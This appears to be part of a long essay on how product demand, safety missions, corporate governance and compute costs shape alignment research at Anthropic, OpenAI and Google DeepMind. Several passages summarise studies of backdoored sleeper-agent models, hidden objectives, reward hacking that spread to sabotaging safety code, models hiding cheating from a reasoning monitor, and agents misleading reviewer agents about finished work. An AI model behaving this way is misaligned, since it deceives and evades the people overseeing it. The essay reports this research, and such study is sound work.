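This is one user's experience of unusually hard tasks, and Anthropic has since released newer models. The author also gave about a 70 per cent chance that these particular problems would be much smaller within a year, but was more pessimistic about work that no program can check and on which human experts often disagree. That includes much long-horizon alignment research, which many researchers hope to hand over to AI systems.

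Whether commercial fixes help research on aligning future systems depends on how companies make them. A company could collect more training data for the tasks its customers and its own engineers care about, which would help that research little. Or it could find a general method that makes a model try equally hard whether or not anyone can check the result. Redwood Research expects the general method to solve most of the problem, as long as the model isn't deliberately deceiving its developers. But a company doesn't have to choose that method if the narrower fix satisfies customers.

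### What the companies published

If product need shapes alignment research, the companies' papers should show it. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 technical safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included papers that appeared on the companies' websites or had a first author who worked at one of the companies, and assigned each to the category that fit it best.

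They also considered three incentives a company might have to do each kind of research: a better reputation with customers and potential staff, help in meeting present or future regulations, and more useful products. The last column of the table summarizes their judgements about usefulness.

| Research area | Papers | Share | Would it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% | Yes for RLHF, not yet for methods such as debate |
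| Interpreting a model's internal workings | 19 | 24% | Indirectly |
| Reliability on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% | Yes, in high-stakes uses |
| Testing for dangerous abilities or aims | 9 | 11% | Perhaps, through what the tests teach |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | 4% | Some of it could make them less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Yes, considerably |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Unlikely soon |
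| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Little, beyond allowing wider use |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 1 | 1% | Little |
| Safety among interacting AI systems | 0 | 0% | Yes, as agents spread |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% | Little, beyond allowing wider use |

The four largest areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and the largest led to ChatGPT. Usefulness explains only part of this pattern. Customers would value honesty highly, but only three of the papers are about it. Companies may have kept some honesty research private because it was valuable, and the study could count only published work.

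Interpretability, working out what a model is doing from its internal numbers, is an exception in the other direction because it came second although its commercial benefits were indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain them better than ordinary corporate incentives do. They left values out of their forecasts because it was hard to say which research a company's values would favor, and because profit might matter more as the sums of money grew.

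The 39 per cent for human feedback also combines improvements to RLHF, which produce results quickly, with debate and similar methods, which might need years of research. The study predicted that companies would concentrate on the quicker work. This prediction applies the first forecast within a single research area.

The data end in July 2024, when chatbots were still the main product and few customers left an AI system to work alone for hours. As agents spread, some of the small categories became commercially useful. For example, in the March 2025 paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, OpenAI researchers showed that a second model could read an AI system's written reasoning and catch it cheating on coding tasks. They also showed that penalizing the system for thoughts about cheating could teach it to hide those thoughts and keep cheating.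 This work bears on both honesty and control, and coding agents that cheat are also a problem for paying customers.

A second survey casts doubt on the idea that selling a product makes a company study it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with high-risk matters that arise in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, or invented facts.

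Strauss and colleagues argue that a company has little reason to publish evidence that could drive customers away or help someone sue it. There is some reason to doubt that this is the main cause, because the universities had no products to protect and their figure was still only 6 per cent. However, outside researchers lack the data that companies have on how people use the models. The need to sell products gives a company a reason to find out about such harms, but not to tell anyone else about them.

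Legal and public pressure has changed this somewhat since the survey ended. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Two months later, the company published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or emotional dependence. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's model, looking for cases in which it might have distorted people's beliefs or made their decisions for them. Both projects depended on records that only the companies held.

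### A forecast about deliberately misaligned models

Delaney and colleagues also predicted that three areas would stay neglected: deliberately misaligned models, safety among interacting AI systems, and safety by design. More than two years later, we can check those predictions.

Researchers build misaligned models on purpose so they can experiment on them, much as biologists use mice. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when a request gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior.

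According to the 2024 study, a company had little reason to do such work. It would not improve current products, and the publicity might alarm people or encourage regulation. The work could also help a plaintiff show that the company had known about a danger. But the study said that Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the approach, might continue anyway.

Anthropic did continue. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), its researchers gave a model a secret aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers told a model about ways to cheat on coding exercises and then trained it on exercises like those used to train Claude. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave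 in other ways, including sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, most of the wider misbehavior did not develop.

OpenAI also took up the approach, which the study had not predicted. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, showed that models trained on bad advice in narrow subjects, such as health or car maintenance, gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers found an internal pattern associated with the change, and a small amount of further training on good answers could reverse the change. Google DeepMind's part is smaller. Two of its researchers co-wrote *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), but people outside the company led the work, so the 2024 study's method would have counted the paper for Google DeepMind only if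 it appeared on the company's website.

Product need can explain some of this. Companies train models on coding exercises that may have loopholes, and customers train models further on their own data. A company that sells either kind of model wants to know whether a narrow flaw in training can make the model behave badly in general. Product need does not explain the game of finding a hidden objective or *Sleeper Agents*, which came out before any customer had that sort of problem. Both look more like a result of Anthropic's mission.

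A company's concern for its reputation is harder to separate from its mission. Papers about dangerous models attract worrying headlines, as the study argued, but they also impress the researchers an AI company wants to hire and support its claim to take safety seriously. Anthropic and OpenAI both published, though neither product needs nor a wish to avoid bad publicity required them to. The forecast probably went wrong because it treated reputation as mainly what customers and journalists think, and because work with no commercial use in 2024 had one by 2025.

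The study was more accurate about safety among interacting AI systems. It noted that DeepMind was already doing related work that the study's search had missed. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a later paper by Google DeepMind researchers, considers how to govern large groups of AI agents that trade and cooperate. The obstacle the study identified remains. When systems from several companies cause harm together, it is hard to say which company should fix the problem or take the blame.

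The obstacle is smaller when all the agents come from one company. The Redwood Research essay describes running groups of Anthropic's agents in which some reviewed the work of others. Agents sometimes wrote reports that persuaded the reviewers the work was finished when it wasn't. A customer who sees this knows whom to complain to. Companies should therefore work on failures among their own agents well before failures between their agents and a competitor's.

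Safety by design has changed least. It means building AI in a fundamentally different way that would make its safety easier to prove, instead of training a large neural network and then testing it. The 2024 study described such research as too distant from the companies' business, and no frontier AI company has since based its main models on an alternative approach. The larger commitments have come from elsewhere, including Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, and £59 million from a British government agency. Of the three areas, this one is the least likely to give a company a better product within a few years.

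### Did alignment research mainly speed up AI?

Some alignment researchers regard the commercial success of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a failure. Ngo argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much to advance AI capabilities over the past decade, and that the term "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning as a result. The main example is RLHF, which researchers justified as the first stage of a longer program for supervising very capable systems. Ngo writes that, "to a first approximation", the next stage never came.

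Ngo complains that people who meant to favor safety over capabilities ended up doing roughly the opposite, though Ngo does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. These people always had an argument for why their project was an exception. One was that someone else would do the work anyway. Another was that rapid progress now would use up the easy improvements and so prevent a more dangerous jump later. Ngo replies that when researchers apply this reasoning to computing power, investment and algorithms in turn, nothing remains to slow progress down.

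Christiano had defended the work on human feedback three years earlier, arguing that researchers could not study how RLHF fails until someone had built it, and that debate and related methods use the same components. He also thought the work had little effect on the pace of AI. He made what he called a wild guess that his own work from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. He reasoned that other people would have adopted RLHF before long, and that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well.

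Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano's post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and had made it easy for many people to try, at a time when few had noticed how good language models had become. Their views turned out to be closer than they had seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5 per cent to it. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later.

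They continued to disagree about whether a cheaper method would have worked. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023, which called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some users. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. If so, RLHF made the difference between a chatbot Microsoft could sell and one that embarrassed it. That would be good evidence, but nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained the model.

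Ngo uses the InstructGPT result to make the same point, but describes the 175-billion-parameter model as already trained on people's example answers. That model was the original GPT-3, which had no such training, so the comparison cannot show how far examples alone would have gone. The InstructGPT paper also reports that labelers preferred RLHF models to models of equal size trained only on examples. This supports Ngo and Habryka, though the advantage is much less dramatic than a hundredfold difference in size.

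Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising advanced AI, accepted in a long reply to Ngo below *What just happened?* that alignment work had increased AI's commercial value and sped up investment. Marks argued that this was almost bound to happen because many of the most visible problems with AI products are alignment problems, and progress on deeper problems would probably improve current models too. For Marks, the question was whether the benefits had outweighed these effects, and Ngo had not tried to measure the benefits. Marks thought AI systems could easily have turned out worse, for instance by causing more havoc or by not reasoning in text that people can read.

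Another reply in the same discussion was that companies will fix the faults they can easily see, because those faults drive customers away, and that if safety researchers fix them first, AI arrives sooner and nobody gains extra time to work on the problems that are hard to see. One commenter objected that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix without being alarming enough to make the world pause until it is solved, so leaving it alone might not gain any time either. The disagreement is about how governments and the public react to visible failures, and the history of RLHF can't settle it.

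Ngo, Christiano and Marks all describe work that made AI products better, though they disagree about how much else it achieved. For a forecast about alignment teams, that commercial benefit matters more than whether RLHF did more good than harm. If an AI company reports that it is spending more on alignment, the extra money may all be going to the modern equivalents of RLHF, so the increase is weak evidence about its long-horizon work.

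### What product need does to the forecasts

Two of the five forecasts look wrong for product-linked alignment work. The fourth is that insulated groups' results go unused, but OpenAI and DeepMind both adopted RLHF, and it became central to what they sell. The fifth is that research declines after a company loses market power. Competition made it harder for AT&T's successor to pay for basic research, but an AI company whose customers can switch to a better-behaved model has more reason to improve its own model's behavior.

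The second forecast, absorption, also becomes more likely for this work. Marks notes that researchers whose main motive isn't safety can often do the alignment work that goes into products. A company can therefore need the work without needing a separate alignment team, and OpenAI had already moved RLHF into a product-facing team before ChatGPT existed. Publication of this work should also fall first, because competitors most want to copy methods that improve a product. Marks mentions commercial value as one reason for publishing less than before.

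The first forecast holds, and it is bad for long-horizon alignment work. Product needs support that work only when it happens to explain a fault in a model the company sells now, as the experiments on cheating at coding exercises did. Research on debate, safety by design and supervising systems whose work people can't judge has mostly lacked a connection to current products, so a company that funds it needs a reason other than customer demand.

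## Safety missions and whether they bind a company

The missions of OpenAI and Anthropic are supposed to be their reason to fund long-horizon alignment work. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Some of its senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they disagreed with the company about how seriously to take AI's dangers.

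A mission is easy to follow until it conflicts with profit. It then binds the company only if someone prefers the mission and has the power to insist on it. The law could require directors to put the mission first, or a body devoted to the mission could choose the directors. Researchers could also threaten to leave, and customers could take their business elsewhere.

### Legal duties

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance three things. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists them as shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

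This duty gives directors wide discretion. Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each interest, and the state's courts will usually accept the judgement of informed directors who have no personal stake. Suppose a board has $200 million to spend on either a faster coding agent or research on supervising systems that don't exist yet. The directors could defend either choice. Members of the public couldn't sue over a bad one, because only shareholders with a large enough holding can enforce the balancing duty. So the law protects directors who want to give up some profit for the mission, but does little to make them do so.

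OpenAI started with a stricter duty because it was founded as a charity. A charity's directors must pursue its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they don't. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (defined as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is, so the promise binds the company only if its leaders already want to keep it.

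In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and in October 2025 it replaced this with a public benefit corporation without caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and owns 26 per cent of it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, one of which is that directors deciding a question of safety or security may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This is much stricter than a duty to balance the two. But it isn't obvious that giving alignment researchers fewer chips counts as a question of safety.

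### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic's second safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust elects four of the seven directors and shareholders elect the other three, according to the final prospectus as described in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). A single share owned jointly by the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the shareholders' vote, so the founders can fill all three seats however other shareholders vote. That share lapses only if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

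Choosing a majority of the board gives the Trust considerable power, but on Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be excellent judges of a chief executive, but none made their name in alignment research. They are also several steps from the decisions that matter to an alignment team. Trustees choose directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive's managers allocate the chips.

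The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally, though, the chief executive or a deputy decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, as does the RLHF researcher Paul Christiano, who became a foundation director in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote.

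Google DeepMind has no comparable legal structure binding it to a safety mission. It belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal status, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The Trust elects four directors, and the founders' share decides the other three | The foundation appoints all directors | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its two founders |
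| Who normally judges whether a model is safe enough | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a deputy | Google's management |
| Who can overrule them for the mission's sake | The board, most of which the Trust elects | The foundation and its safety committee | Nobody outside Alphabet's ordinary management and board |
| Main weakness | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust | Many people sit on both boards | Founder control with no duty to a safety mission |

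DeepMind still does alignment research, so a company can have an alignment team without a trust or a charter. But Alphabet could close that team by an ordinary management decision, while at the other two companies somebody would at least have standing to object.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not worries about AI safety, so the episode is not a clear example of a conflict between mission and profit. It is better evidence that the board's greatest power, its undisputed legal right to dismiss the chief executive,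 gave it little control once staff and investors were ready to go elsewhere.

### Staff and customers

That episode also shows that staff can be powerful without protecting the mission. OpenAI's employees had many reasons to want Altman back, and one was probably financial, since the company was about to let them sell shares at a high price.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of what staff can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had won them over, and that other companies then nearly always became more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says something similar sometimes happens with customers. The mechanism is plausible because so few people can do this research, but the evidence is Amodei's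 recollection of his own recruiting.

A threat to leave works only until people carry it out. Once they leave, the company has fewer staff who would object to the next cut, and their replacements have already accepted its new priorities. A stock market listing makes this harder to predict, because employees who are able to sell their shares can afford to resign on principle but also lose money if the price falls.

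In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon improve itself faster than people can understand or control. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. It does not ask the signers' employers to slow down alone, and it says every company is under intense competitive pressure not to. If more than a thousand insiders believe this, staff pressure on a single company probably has limits, even where most staff care about safety.

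Customers protect long-horizon alignment work even less, because they have no practical way of knowing whether a company is studying systems it might build in five years. A good reputation depends on visible things such as published policies and reports, which a company can keep up while the research behind them shrinks.

### A promise dropped and a delay chosen

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 was an attempt to turn the mission into rules. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would need stronger safeguards, and it promised to pause training if it couldn't put them in place in time. A rule like this should help long-horizon alignment work, because a company that can't train its next model until it has solved a problem has a good reason to pay people to work on it early.

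Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moves many of the strictest safeguards into the second category. In their place, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

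The company gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments had not adopted rules of their own, as it had hoped. Some safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a determined state, might be impossible for any company acting alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

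Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, welcomed the reports but worried about losing fixed thresholds. He thought danger could then build up gradually without setting off an alarm. A blunter objection is that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as its models were becoming capable enough for the promise to matter.

Kaplan has a serious argument, because if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead. But Kaplan is using the mission to justify the choice that also makes the most money, so an outsider can't tell whether the mission or the money decided it. A mission that fails to bind a company in this way is harder to notice than shareholders overruling the founders. The founders can stay in charge, keep believing in the mission and conclude each time that it requires them to keep up with their competitors.

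The policy puts a check on this reasoning. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk report is adequate. But when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' systems make the danger unavoidable, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

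Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model even though no rule required it to. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. No particular incident had prompted the decision. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company needed to slow the improvement of its models so that work on the risks could keep up.

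Assessments of how much the delay set the company back differ. In a passage posted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thought the model behind the estimate somewhat understated the effect. The two claims are compatible because research continues during the delay, so little progress towards later systems is lost even though a product could reach customers weeks late. The estimate covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities, not how much safer the extra work will make the next model.

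As an experiment, Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to do research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check on Lifland's. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared the company's plans to a driver in fog near a cliff who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about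 the 14-day wait, he revised the slower speed to 85.

A company without a safety mission might also have made some of these decisions. Better security, for example, protects an asset that cost billions of dollars to build. OpenAI paused training in July 2026 after a breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the incident forced the pause. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of a mission because nothing forced it and the company had already freed itself from any duty to stop.

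Rojas reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to safety work, including alignment. This part of the announcement got less attention, but it may be the most important for alignment teams. The old labs mostly moved people the other way, from open-ended research towards products. It is too early to know how long these employees will stay, or how much of their work concerns future systems rather than the next Claude.

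After some smaller changes of pace at Anthropic in the summer, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowing and "not just ad hoc decisions". The same complaint applies to the November delay, because a company that slows down when its leaders think it wise can speed up again if they change their minds.

### Shareholders, suppliers and bills

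Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. It raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If Anthropic follows the pattern of the old labs, trouble should start at this point, as it did at DuPont when an activist investor took on the company.

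Anthropic's founders seem to have prepared for that. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported beforehand that their extra votes would help insulate them from outside shareholders. In its filing, Anthropic warns buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Even an activist who bought every share on the market could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google owns 13.4 per cent, but their shares carry no general vote.

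The same rules make it hard for ordinary shareholders to defend the mission. Sharma found that outside investors can sue to enforce the Trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 per cent of a particular class of votes for a year. If the founders and the trustees both lost interest in safety, hardly anyone else could hold them to it. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) says the arrangement may protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but leaves a small group to decide what safety requires.

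Investors also seem to have accepted the delay. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before the announcement and were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85, in early trading after it. A few hours of trading can't show why people were buying. They may have liked the caution, or noticed that the delay didn't affect any product on sale.

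Anthropic's bills may put more pressure on it than votes do. The company orders computing capacity long before it needs it, and Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion annualized. Growth should raise that figure, and the company kept about $117 billion from its share sales, so it can afford to miss six weeks. If growth stopped, the commitments would still be due, and a long pause would be much harder to pay for. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, any board serious about safety should ask its finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost.

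Anthropic chose the delay while it was rich. AT&T and Xerox were also generous to their scientists while they were rich, and made cuts later. The decision is therefore consistent both with a binding mission and with that older pattern.

Anthropic's description of itself to investors gives some grounds to doubt that its safety mission binds it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, treats pacing as a matter for the whole industry, and expects to lose to rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. That imbalance is weak evidence, since such filings are meant to warn investors. The remarks about pacing are stronger evidence,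 but a month later Anthropic did slow down a little on its own.

OpenAI may face the same test. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) described the two companies as racing to list. On present terms the OpenAI Foundation appoints every OpenAI director, so outside shareholders couldn't vote out its board either. But investors didn't need votes in 2023, because they had money and could offer the staff jobs elsewhere, and no charter can remove that leverage.

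### The old labs had missions too

Old corporate labs also had missions beyond profit, so the contrast between them and mission-driven AI companies is less sharp than it seems. From 1907 AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, promoted universal service, a single telephone system that would reach everyone. Regulators let the company keep its monopoly on the understanding that it would provide good service at a fair price. A Bell Labs scientist who made long-distance calls clearer or cheaper could reasonably see this work as public service. Xerox gave PARC a loftier and vaguer purpose, to develop what Xerox's chief executive called "the architecture of information".

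AT&T's mission lasted about as long as the monopoly that paid for it, so it is hard to know how much the mission alone bound the company. Regulators imposed a duty on AT&T, and telephone subscribers paid for it. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted safety missions, but they have to compete with each other for the money to carry them out.

Many scientists at the old labs also had a personal mission, to do science and publish it, and there is good evidence that people will accept lower salaries for that. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts and had several job offers. The most able scientists tend to get both the best pay and the most freedom, so Stern held ability constant by comparing the offers each person had received. Jobs that let people pursue and publish their own research paid roughly a fifth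 to a quarter less.

In the economists' model, this lowers γ, the price of a unit of research. A mission could do the same for an AI company if alignment researchers accept lower pay to work on a problem they think important. The saving may be small, though, because computing makes up so much of the cost. In a hypothetical case, a researcher could earn $1 million a year elsewhere and uses $2 million of computing a year. If she accepts 20 per cent less pay, the annual cost of her work falls from $3 million to $2.8 million, or about 7 per cent.

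The biologists Stern studied accepted lower pay for the freedom to publish, not for a safety mission, so the size of the discount may not be the same for safety researchers. The old labs could also offer that freedom, but IBM and DuPont still cut back their science, so lower salaries may delay a cut without preventing it.

### Forecasts for a company with a mission

The first forecast is that money moves to work that products use. A safety mission can counteract this, and Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people is the best example so far. But the company's leaders have to value long-horizon alignment work specifically, not just safety in general, and have enough money that they aren't choosing between research and next month's computing bill. If either condition is missing, even a company that is sincere about its mission could spend its entire safety budget on its next product.

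A mission does little to stop a company from absorbing separate groups. The Trust and the foundation have powers over directors and model releases, but not over whether an alignment team keeps its own name and manager. Leaders who believe the whole company works on safety may even think a separate team is unnecessary.

A safety mission is more likely to keep a company publishing. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on other companies adopting Anthropic's safety methods, so a leader who believes in it will count some of what rivals learn as a gain and has a reason to keep publishing safety findings, though not methods that also improve a competitor's product. The fourth forecast is that insulated groups' results go unused. A mission helps with this only if it persuades the people who train the main models, and none of the structures above affects them directly.

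The fifth forecast changes most. Founder control should delay or prevent the kind of investor campaign that ended DuPont's lab, for as long as the founders stay and agree. It doesn't protect research if the company loses market power, because a company that can't pay its suppliers will have to cut something, whoever holds the votes. Founder control also makes the timing harder to predict from the old labs, because their decline took decades and involved many managers and shareholders, while a few founders who changed their minds could end a research program almost immediately.

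## Short time horizons in AI and their effect on research choices

Founders who believe in long-horizon alignment work still have to decide how long to wait for results. Basic research at the old corporate labs often took a long time to produce results, which made it hard to defend. Many alignment researchers expect far more capable systems within a few years, so their work might prove useful sooner. But the same expectation gives them and their employers reasons to drop slow projects.

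### What a delay costs

A company that waits for a payoff gives up whatever it could have earned with the money in the meantime. To allow for this, it discounts the payoff:

value today = payoff / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a company wants a return of 12 per cent a year from risky projects. A payoff of 100 is worth about 18 today if it arrives in 15 years (100 / 1.12^15) and about 71 if it arrives in 3. If the research costs 40, the company loses 22 on the slow project and gains 31 on the fast one, even though the two discoveries are equally good. At that cost, it should turn down any project with the same payoff that takes longer than about eight years. Xerography took longer than that to go from invention to a copier on sale.

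The formula leaves out some of the harm of delay. Over fifteen years a research director could expect to answer to several chief executives, and the company might sell the business that was going to use the discovery.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a much shorter horizon. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, the team writes that it wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years. It especially values work that would do so in two to five years, because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive by then. At a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, a payoff of 100 is worth about 80 today if it comes in two years and about 57 if it comes in five, so the old objection to research is much weaker.

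Some of it remains, because AI changes so fast that a finding may be out of date before anyone needs it. If each year brings a one-in-five chance that a change in how companies build AI makes the finding useless, the 71 falls to about 36 after three years. Three years is also a long time at an AI company. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a four-year plan but lasted less than a year.

### Computing power and its rival uses

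Short horizons also make research more expensive. A company that expects powerful systems soon wants to use its processors to train them, and it needs the same processors to serve customers. Suppose an alignment project needs processors that cost $1 million to run, and customers would pay $3 million for the service those processors could provide. The project then costs the company $3 million in lost revenue. If demand grows until customers would pay $5 million, the cost rises to $5 million, even if the research doesn't change. In the economists' model, this is a rise in γ, the price of a unit of research.

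The old labs also spent money that product divisions wanted, but their equipment was harder to reassign. A telephone company couldn't use a furnace for purifying germanium to carry calls, while an AI company can switch a processor from research to products within hours.

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how AI is changing the company's own research, describes how quickly computing power was reassigned after one model was restricted. On 7 August, early signs that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to limit where researchers could run it. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. OpenAI concluded that restricted computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". The figures cover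 only reinforcement learning, so they show computing power moving between research projects but don't measure moves from alignment to products. They do suggest that a slow project can't expect its computing power to be held for it.

Research can get more computing power than customers do. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, with less going to serving customers or to training runs. Most of those experiments were presumably aimed at more capable models, so alignment researchers were competing for computing power with colleagues as well as customers. Competition from customers has grown since then. OpenAI's September 2026 essay *The work now within reach* describes a market far beyond today's uses of AI and the extra capacity the company needs to serve it.

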